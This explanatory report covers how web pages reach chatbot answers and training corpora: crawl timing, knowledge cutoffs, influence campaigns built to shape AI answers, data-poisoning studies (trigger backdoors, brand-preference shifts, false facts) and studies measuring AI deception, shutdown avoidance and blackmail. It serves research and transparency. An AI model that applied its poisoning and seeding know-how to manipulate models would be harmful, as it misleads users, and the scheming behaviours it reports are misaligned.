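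Common Crawl published its own account in January 2026, written by Burns, who also works on search marketing and GEO at the software company Intuit. Burns repeats the argument that frequent crawling leads to more training text. However, Burns considers genuine authority "likely the primary factor" behind the correlation between rank and AI citations, and overrepresentation in training data only a possible contributor.

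The correlation is weaker than it appears. Facebook has the highest rank, but it was blocking Common Crawl's crawler by 2024, so its rank does little to get its text into the archive. Other domains near the top, such as googleapis.com and gstatic.com, supply code and files to other websites and contain little a chatbot could cite. Wikipedia ranks only 14th, but Yesilyurt describes an analysis of 680 million citations in which it was ChatGPT's most cited source.

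Fame alone could produce the rest of the correlation. When a newspaper becomes well known, more sites link to it, which raises its harmonic centrality. More people also write about it, so its name appears throughout the training text even if the crawler never fetches the newspaper itself. Search engines also rank it higher, so chatbots retrieve it more often. Preliminary figures from the marketer Brie Moreau, which Common Crawl cites, support the last step. Pages ranked first on Google had a 46% to 48% chance of an AI citation, compared with about 20% for pages ranked tenth.

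Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would compare sites with similar fame and search rankings but different harmonic centrality, using models with search switched off. Yesilyurt admits not knowing whether the rank has predictive value of its own, but ends the same article by calling it "one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations". More frequent crawling may not add much training text anyway, since developers such as Olmo 3's keep only one copy of each page.

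### Websites made for Israel's government

Israel's campaigns are unusually well documented because they fall under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires firms that try to influence the American public for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, disclose their contracts and file copies of what they distribute. Two firms, Clock Tower X and Piro, have filed under it for work they do for Israel through the advertising group Havas.

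| Firm and period | Amount | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X, September to December 2025 | $6 million | Mostly media for young audiences, plus websites meant to affect chatbots |
| Clock Tower X, April to October 2026 | $4.5 million a month | Digital advertising |
| Piro, order of April 2026 | $900,000 | Mostly video |
| Piro, order of July 2026 | $100,000 | Research and written content |

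Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, leads Clock Tower X, which registered on 18 September 2025, according to Sludge (2025). Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, quotes the first contract as promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This is unusually direct evidence of intent to shape AI answers, but the wording doesn't show whether the content was meant for training or retrieval. Clock Tower X's filing of June 2026 covers payments of $31.5 million over seven months and doesn't mention chatbots, so the whole sum can't be assumed to be spending on AI answers.

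Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes nine websites that the campaign's strategists designed around how AI platforms select content. The strategists built a simulated AI platform and checked whether it drew on the sites. One site, paxpoint.org, presents Israel as committed to peace. In March 2026, the firm Clock Tower X filed a page from that site, *Promised Reform, Old Practice*. The page criticises the Palestinian Authority and carries a notice that the firm distributes the material for the State of Israel.

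Piro's work led to a more controversial site, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. It published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Many headlines are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026). The reports have no bylines, and journalists found no sign that the institute exists as a separate legal entity.

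Most of Piro's money was for a $900,000 pilot in "digital storytelling", including $400,000 for video production, according to the work order attached to its *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The smaller order, which The Jerusalem Post dates to 20 July, fits the reports much better because it paid for research and "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" for Israel's Foreign Ministry.

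Some evidence suggests that chatbots retrieve these sites. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a check in which ChatGPT found several Hanover reports but warned that the institute's origins and funding were disputed. In other tests, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited Clock Tower X's sites.

There is much less evidence about training. Antipov says Common Crawl captured Clock Tower X's pages 912 times between January and June 2026, but doesn't name a source. If the figure is right, those captures were fewer than one in 12 million of the pages archived in those months, and most of them cover subjects that a lot of other text also covers. No one has shown that any model was trained on either firm's pages.

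### Partisan sites posing as local news

American political groups also run websites that look like independent local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime". NewsGuard's analysts tested leading chatbots on them before the November 2026 midterm elections and reported that the chatbots cited such sites nearly half the time (excerpted in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026).

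The figure applies only to questions about candidates and issues the sites had covered, so it doesn't mean half of all election answers relied on them. It fits the pattern of data voids. A race for a state legislature may get a handful of articles from real newspapers, and a partisan site can publish as many in an afternoon. The chatbots cited the sites, so this is also evidence of retrieval.

### Disclosure and platform rules

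The organisers of the Israeli campaigns defend them mainly by pointing to disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* describes Parscale's operation as relatively transparent for a foreign agent's, though not transparent enough for some critics. Gizmodo quotes the Hanover Institute's response to complaints about its missing bylines: "Accountability for the material is not anonymous." According to Antipov, the institute acknowledges its funding but maintains that the sponsor doesn't choose topics, see drafts or approve conclusions. Even if this is true, the sponsor is still paying for a project meant to serve Israel's Foreign Ministry. The institute added its section on funding only after the first press reports about it.

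Disclosure works less well when people get a claim through a chatbot. A visitor to paxpoint.org can see the notice about the State of Israel, but a chatbot's user sees it only if the chatbot includes it in the answer. The notice could also be lost before training, because text extractors often discard footers, and a model could then learn the claim without the sponsor's name. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

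Spam rules cover some of these practices. The Google policy that penalises misuse of expired domains also prohibits publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software write them. Publishing platforms have their own rules, and Liu and colleagues note that some GEO sellers may break them by coordinating posts and faking engagement.

Enforcement is difficult because a paid post can look like any other. Of the 22 publishing platforms Liu and colleagues tested, 18 reviewed new posts within minutes or with no visible delay. The researchers advise against labelling a single page as paid GEO without outside evidence. Signs of a campaign include near-identical posts on several platforms at about the same time, and accounts that suddenly change subject, as the $14 seller's accounts had. The platform that hosts a post has access to the account's history,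 but the search tool that cites the post usually doesn't.

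## From publication to a model's knowledge cutoff

A new post can reach a chatbot's answers through search within an hour, as the $14 posts did on Doubao. Reaching them through training takes months at best, and a finished model never learns from a page published after its developer stopped collecting text. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date beyond which it has learned little or nothing about the world from its training text.

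### The parts of the delay

Before a page can affect a model that people use, a crawler must discover its address and capture the page. The archive must then release the snapshot, and a developer must build a corpus from it, train a model on that corpus, and put the model on sale.

The time before capture varies most. A page on a well-linked site may be in the next monthly crawl. A page with a 5% chance of capture in each crawl takes 14 crawls, or more than a year, to reach a better-than-even chance of having been captured (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%).

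The next two steps, crawling the web and releasing the snapshot, are quick. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl took two weeks, and the archive announced its December 2025 snapshot before the end of that year. A company with its own crawler doesn't have to wait for a public snapshot. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic describes using its crawler, ClaudeBot, alongside public and private datasets and text generated by other models.

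Corpus building can take much longer, at least for open corpora. When Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb in 2026, its newest crawl was from June 2025. Olmo 3's training corpus included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, which was at least 21 months old when the model came out in 2025.

Developers rarely publish separate dates for when they finish building a corpus and when they finish training, so the best available measure of the remaining delay is the gap between a model's stated cutoff and its release.

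### Stated cutoffs and release dates

The table gives that gap to the nearest month. Where a developer names only a month, the count starts at the end of it.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
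| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | 5; 19 |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 14 |

Most of these dates come from the developers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give the release and cutoff dates for the two older Claude models. The release date of Fable 5.2 is in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but its cutoff comes from the listing *Claude Fable 5.2* in TrustList, a software directory. The cutoff for OpenAI's model is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and its release date is in LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, so most users got it a little later.

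The Gemini cutoffs are in Google's *Gemini models* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, and the release dates are in Google's log of changes to its developer service. Gemma 4's cutoff is in Google's summary of the model's training data. The table omits GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026, because their cutoffs are unconfirmed.

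Release dates are an unreliable guide to those cutoffs. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 but has the same cutoff, so a page published in July 2026 was too late for both. Gemma 4 is the only model in the table with open weights, which anyone can download. Its 14-month gap is the longest except for the one measured from the older of Gemini 3.8 Flash's two dates, but one model isn't enough to tell whether open-weight models generally lag further behind.

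### One page's timeline

Suppose an author publishes an essay on 4 May 2026. Common Crawl's crawler finds a link to it in June, skips it in July and captures it in August. A developer then uses the August snapshot as the newest text in a corpus.

| Date | Step | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026 | The author publishes the essay | 0 |
| 12 June | The crawler discovers the address | 39 |
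| 14 August | The crawler captures the page | 102 |
| 31 August | The snapshot is available | 119 |
| 30 September | The developer finishes the corpus | 149 |
| 30 November | Training ends | 210 |
| 31 December | The developer releases the model | 241 |

The example assumes that the essay passes every filter. The capture date falls within the real August crawl. The four months from the end of August to the model's release match the most common gap among current models, but the way the example divides those months is a guess.

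The same essay could have reached a model sooner if ClaudeBot had fetched it in May or June and Anthropic had kept it. Fable 5.1 could then have been trained on it and gone on sale 120 days after the essay was published. The essay came out four days too late for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the effective cutoff differs

A model may know much less about the last months before its stated cutoff than about earlier ones. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes the training data cutoff, when the text ends, from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but its training text runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the two dates are the same. Anthropic may now cover recent months better, or it may only have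 changed how it sets the dates.

Recent months are thinly covered partly because crawlers have had less time to collect pages from them. A page that has been online for a year has had twelve chances to enter Common Crawl's archive, while a page from last month has had only one. Common Crawl prioritizes new addresses, which should narrow that gap. People also keep writing about an event for years afterwards, so a corpus that ends in June 2026 has only a few weeks of news reports about an event in May and none of the later histories or court rulings.

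Text from before a change can also outnumber text from after it, because developers pool many snapshots. Suppose Common Crawl has captured a company's page 40 times, and only the last three captures name the current chief executive. A corpus deduplicated only within each snapshot, as FineWeb is, would keep all 40 copies, 37 of which name the predecessor. A model trained on them could easily give the old name, even if its developer accurately states a cutoff after the change.

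*Dated Data* (2024) was an early study that measured this effect. It took resources that exist in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia articles, and tested which version a model predicted best. It called that version's date the effective cutoff. For many models, especially the newer ones at the time, the effective cutoff was far from the one the developer had reported.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" traces the mismatch between models' reported cutoffs and the dates their knowledge actually reflects to two causes. First, new Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old text, because a page fetched this month may be a copy of something written years ago. Second, duplicate removal handles successive versions of a page badly. Exact matching keeps both versions of a lightly edited article, and MinHash may keep only the old one.

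The study measured cutoffs separately for each resource, because a model can be trained on a recent copy of one and an old copy of another. Olmo 3's sources also end at different dates, so a single stated cutoff would not describe them all.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on time-sensitive factual questions to find the date after which their answers get worse. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the benchmark put the cutoff at September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's declared cutoff of July 2024. The training text may well run into 2024 but contain too little about those months for the model to answer reliably. The estimate is also less certain than it would be for a better-informed model, because gpt-oss-120b's scores had less room for a visible drop. Its average before the detected cutoff was only 0.72, compared with 1.7 for Grok-4 and 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.

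Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for testing it. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, it gave September 2021, two years before the measured date and almost three before the declared one. They suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model too cautious. It may also have picked up the date from text about the first ChatGPT, which had that cutoff and whose answers people copied widely online. The model also gave users little warning about questions it was likely to get wrong. It refused 5.9% of questions from before the measured cutoff and 32.2% of later ones, so it still tried to answer about two-thirds of the questions it was least likely to get right.

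### Refreshing an existing model

A developer can give a model newer knowledge without starting again, either by adding recent text late in training or by training a finished model further. Anthropic probably built Fable 5.1 from an earlier model, because two months is very little time to pretrain a model of that size from scratch, test it and release it, though its documentation doesn't describe the process.

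An update to a model's knowledge may not cover every subject, as the Gemini models show. Gemini 3 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025. Gemini 3.6 Flash belongs to the same series and builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its model card, the developer's published description, lists March 2026. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash also lists March 2026, but adds that in some domains, which it doesn't name, the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". The most likely explanation is that Google trained an older base model further on recent text about selected subjects.

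For a seeder, the older date may matter more. A refresh uses far less text than pretraining, so the developer can be more selective. If Google was as selective as Olmo 3's developers were in the late stage, a personal essay from late 2025 could fall well before Gemini 3.8 Flash's stated cutoff and still have had almost no chance of reaching the model.

### Why users rarely notice the lag

Most users never notice these gaps, because chatbots search the web for recent information. Someone who asks about yesterday's election gets an answer from today's news reports, whether the model's training text ended two or nineteen months ago.

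Developers also supply some recent facts through system prompts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes part of the one for Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations. The passage describes a suspension connected with export controls, explains that the events came after the model's training cutoff, and instructs the model to look for newer information when it can search. Without that notice, the model might have denied that the suspension happened.

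People who publish text for models to train on can easily misread the result when they check their progress by asking a chatbot. If Fable 5.2 repeats an argument that first appeared online in August 2026, the argument came from search, the prompt or the model's own reasoning, because its training text ended in June. If the argument appeared online before the cutoff, the model may have learned it in training, but it could still have come from one of those other sources.

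### Archived copies outlast corrections

Once a crawler has captured a page, the copy stays in that snapshot, and developers can use it many years later. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, includes pages that Common Crawl captured in 2013. If an author deletes a page, later crawls will miss it, but anyone building a corpus can still use the earlier captures.

Whether a correction replaces the mistake depends on how the developer removes duplicates. Suppose Common Crawl captures a page with a wrong figure in ten snapshots, and the author then either corrects it or takes it down. If the corrected page is similar enough for MinHash to match it with the old one, the corpora would contain roughly these copies, before any repetition for other reasons:

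| What the author does | FineWeb's method | Olmo 3's method |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the page, and Common Crawl captures it twice more | 10 wrong, 2 corrected | 1 corrected |
| Corrects the page, but Common Crawl doesn't return | 10 wrong | 1 wrong |
| Deletes the page | 10 wrong | 1 wrong |

Olmo 3's developers keep the newest capture of a page, so a corrected version can replace the one with the error. If the page is deleted instead, there is no newer capture to replace the old one. For an author who wants future models to stop learning a mistake, correcting the page and leaving it online is therefore usually better than deleting it. The new version may still take a long time to reach the archive, because Common Crawl's crawler returns less often to pages that have not changed for years. The author also has no control over reprints on other people's sites.

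Existing corpora are even harder to change. Even if Common Crawl removed a page from its archive, the text would remain in every dataset that developers had already built and copied.

### Reaching a particular model generation

To reach a particular generation of models, text has to be published before their cutoff, which the developer usually announces only after it has passed. Several models often share a cutoff, so a new model doesn't always mean another chance to be included. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all have training or reliable cutoffs of January 2026. A page published that February was too late for all four, but in time for Opus 5, which has a May cutoff, and for Fable 5.1.

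Adding the waits together gives a rough estimate of how long before a model's release a page would need to be published. A page with a 5% chance of capture per crawl needs 14 months to have an even chance of being in the archive, and a typical current model comes out four months after its cutoff, so the page would have to be online about 18 months before release. For Gemma 4, which came out 14 months after its cutoff, the figure is 28 months. If a crawler picks up the page in its first month, the figures fall to about 5 months for the typical model and 15 for Gemma 4. A captured page would still have to pass the filters.

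Most authors therefore have little reason to aim for a particular model generation. A page that misses one cutoff can still make the next if it stays online, and once a crawler has captured it, later corpora can include it without the author doing anything more.

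## How much text changes a model, and how inclusion is checked

A page that gets into the corpus before the cutoff may still have no noticeable effect, because one page is a tiny part of what a model learns from. The amount of text needed depends on what it is meant to change. A few hundred documents can teach a model a new response to a phrase that appears almost nowhere else. Changing the model's preferences on a subject that other people write about seems much harder.

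### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a rare phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. It took no more documents to attack the largest models than the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

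This attack doesn't require a fixed percentage of the corpus. Earlier researchers had assumed that it would, which would make large models much harder to poison. The assumption probably fails here because ordinary text almost never contains the phrase. The phrase is an extreme data void, so seeded text makes up close to 100% of its uses however large the corpus is. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

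The poisoned models behaved normally unless the trigger phrase appeared, so the result doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's answers about Ukraine. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. People often apply the 250-document figure too widely. For example, DFRLab's audit of Russian and Chinese propaganda cites it as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise a very large model's answers.

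Some behaviours take more than 250 documents to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour. It survived later training when the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, but nearly disappeared when they planted 2,500 documents.

### Shifting a preference between two brands

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary persuasion, planting short questions and answers which claimed that one company or product was better than a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each pair of names, they put 40 texts into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would give the promoted brand's answer the higher probability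 50% of the time, and the unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion weights did so 52.5% of the time.

The table gives the shift in percentage points for the smallest and largest models. The repeat counts are estimates based on the size of the training data.

| Model's weights | Planted share of tokens | Repeats of each text | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 13 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
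| 65 million | 0.01% | 130 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 1,300 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 260 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 2,600 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 26,000 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens. If the texts were about 50 tokens each, like those in the comment study, the 40 texts totaled 2,000 tokens, and the model trained on each one about 260 times (520,000/2,000).

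The number of repeats seems to predict the shift at least as well as the share of the corpus does. At 0.01% of the corpus, the smallest model saw each text about 130 times and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a model with 709 million weights saw each text about 140 times and shifted by 11.1 points. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the two effects, because larger models see each text more times at any fixed share.

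When text is meant to change a model's opinion, its share of the text on the same subject should matter most. Web text comparing Citroën with Renault is probably scarce, so 260 repeats had little to compete with. The same number would presumably have less effect on abortion or the war in Ukraine, but Graf and colleagues did not vary the amount of competing text.

Fine-tuning on ordinary assistant data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The remaining shifts of two or three points could be partly due to chance, because the test had only 20 comparisons per pair of names. When the researchers made the texts more like normal prose by removing the question and answer labels, the largest model's shift after fine-tuning was −0.3 points. The faster fading in larger models may not hold for all planted text, since the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted survived better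 in larger models.

Duplicate removal makes it harder to apply these results to the real web, because the researchers mixed their texts directly into data that had already been filtered. If someone published 260 identical copies of a page, most pipelines would keep only one or a few. Getting the same exposure without repeats would take 10,400 separately worded texts (260 × 40), even though the corpus was far smaller than any used for a leading model. Identical comments on otherwise different pages are a partial exception, because MinHash compares whole pages. But websites' spam controls check for this kind of repetition.

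### False facts

Experiments on false facts also suggest that small amounts of text can have some effect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, an older open corpus, with medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the increase.

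Other researchers fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining and counted the documents used per fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a model typically began to treat a false fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test of 40 false facts on a model with 8 billion weights. Its answers reflected them 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

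The two studies measured belief differently, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Both probably overstate the effect the same documents would have if published on the web, because text added after pretraining is mixed with much less other text.

Variety also matters more for some claims than for others. *Believe It or Not* compared training on 40,000 different documents with training on 2,000 repeated ones, keeping the length of training fixed. The repeated set worked well for plausible facts, but for one very implausible fact it produced a measured belief rate of 50%, compared with 80% for the larger set.

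### What 0.001% of a large corpus would be

Even a tiny percentage of a leading model's corpus is a lot of text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used a sample of Dolma 3 with 500 billion tokens in about 500 million documents, or 1,000 tokens per document. At that average length, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens gives these amounts:

| Share of the corpus | Tokens | Documents |
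|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 150 million | 150,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 15 billion | 15 million |
| 1% | 150 billion | 150 million |

These counts are for documents in the finished corpus, so a seeder would have to publish many more. The roughly 7,000 English Pravda pages that might pass Olmo 3's filters are about a twentieth of the 150,000 documents in the first row.

If the number of times a model sees the text matters more than the text's share of the training data, much less text could be enough. The 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model in the brand experiment equal only about 520 average documents. No one appears to have tested which matters more for ordinary opinions when a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens.

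### Documents about how AI behaves

Many people who write for future models hope to influence how those models behave, and several groups tested a version of this in 2026. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the text was generated stories, news articles and papers about AI systems in difficult situations. The researchers then asked the models thousands of two-choice questions in which one option was something developers would not want, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

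| Training text | Bad choices on questions matched to the documents | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the only one about text that people had actually published, and it suggests that existing writing about AI makes models behave somewhat worse. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data, so the result reflects a large body of writing and gives little evidence of what any one author could change.

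The benefit of the positive documents lasted through fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The harm from the negative documents disappeared after fine-tuning, and the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding 500 million tokens of positive documents in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout.

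OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini, with less encouraging results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that OpenAI added 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, between pretraining and reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. After reasoning training, the positive and negative documents still made some difference on the original multiple-choice questions. But the two sets gave similar results on most of the more realistic chat tests, and neither differed significantly from adding nothing on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Both sets improved behaviour on some chat tests, which OpenAI tentatively attributes to making the subject of AI alignment more prominent. If so, the topic of an essay about AI may matter more than the position its author takes.

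Anthropic's results were better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI significantly reduced bad behaviour in test scenarios. A larger set that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut a model's blackmail rate in one scenario from 65% to 19%. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on rewards for its outputs. Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted in much more detail than the ones OpenAI borrowed, which may explain part of the difference.

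The researchers also disagree about timing. Minder and colleagues added short comments to about 10% of documents, responding to the text in the first person as a well-behaved assistant would. The comments made up only 0.55% of the tokens. Adding them from the start of training improved the model's choices in moral dilemmas, but adding them only near the end did not. Late insertion was still enough to make the model harder to trick into harmful answers. The benefits depended on fine-tuning the model on answers written in the same style.

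Later training can strengthen or cancel what the documents taught. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

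In all these experiments the researchers put the documents into training themselves, in amounts from 14 million to 5.5 billion tokens. An essayist can't choose the stage of training at which a model sees their text or the fine-tuning that follows, and very little ordinary web text reaches the late stage, where the smaller amounts worked. So the results are much better evidence that developers can shape a model this way than that outside writers can.

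### Looking for a text in archives and corpora

The researchers in these experiments knew exactly what their models had trained on. An outside author has to work it out, usually starting with Common Crawl's index. For each address, the index lists when the crawler visited, how the server responded and where the archive keeps its copy. An entry proves that the crawler requested the page, but the copy may be an error message or, as with Glassbridge, a page without its article. The author has to open the copy and look for the text. The author also can't use the index to find reprints at unknown addresses.

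Searching an open corpus is a stronger check, because a match shows that the text got through at least one developer's filters. Infini-gram, a search tool from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, finds exact phrases in corpora of trillions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb for 36 archived Nepenthes pages and found only one, so checking the archive alone can be misleading.

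A match can also be misleading, because it may come from someone else's quotation of the text, and a developer who starts from a published corpus may not use all of it. A search can miss text that is in the corpus if a different extractor changed the spacing or cut the sentence in two.

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute, starts with an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models and finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. A match proves that the wording was in the data, but not that it caused the answer. Common phrases match many documents, and a model can pick up an argument from an essay without reusing any of its sentences. The leading companies keep their training data private, so neither tool can search it.

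### Looking for a text in a model

When the corpus is private, researchers can give a model the opening of a text and see whether it produces the rest, as DFRLab did with the RT article. A long, distinctive continuation from a model without search is close to proof that the model was trained on the text. If a model that had never seen the text guessed each token correctly half the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row would be 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion.

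A model can more easily guess standard wording without having seen the text, so a tester should also try similar texts published after the model's training cutoff. Even a perfect continuation doesn't identify which copy the model trained on. A failed continuation is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model may have trained on a text too few times to recite it. The test also works poorly on ordinary chatbots, because fine-tuning can hide what the underlying model would produce.

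An author can prepare a clearer test by including a unique marker string, such as a long random code, in a page. Some AI benchmarks already include one so that developers can find and exclude their files from training data. If a model can produce the code without searching the web, it almost certainly trained on a copy. A more sensitive test compares the probability the model gives to the published code with those it gives to 999 similar, unpublished codes. If the model has never seen the published code, that code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

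Once other people quote a marker code, it no longer identifies the original page. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting tends to remove such strings while keeping the argument around them, so a missing marker is weak evidence that the text is missing.

Membership tests work without a marker, by comparing how well a model predicts a text with how well it predicts similar texts it can't have trained on. A good score on the text alone proves little, because a model can predict simple or conventional writing well without having trained on it. A single copy also leaves a weak signal, and Shilov and colleagues' test was right only 59% of the time after one. The signal would probably be weaker still for one page among trillions of tokens.

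Suppose 5% of a site's pages were in the training data, and the test is right 59% of the time for both included and excluded pages. The chance that a flagged page was really included is

0.05 × 0.59 / (0.05 × 0.59 + 0.95 × 0.41) = 7%

That is hardly better than the 5% the author started with. Even at 90% accuracy, the chance would be only 32%.

Testing many pages together works better. An author could pair each published essay with an unpublished one of the same kind and date, then count how often the model predicts the published one better. A result of 59 out of 100 could be luck, but 590 out of 1,000 almost certainly isn't. The larger result would suggest that the model trained on at least some of the essays, without showing which ones. The test requires the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, which companies selling access to leading chatbots generally don't provide.
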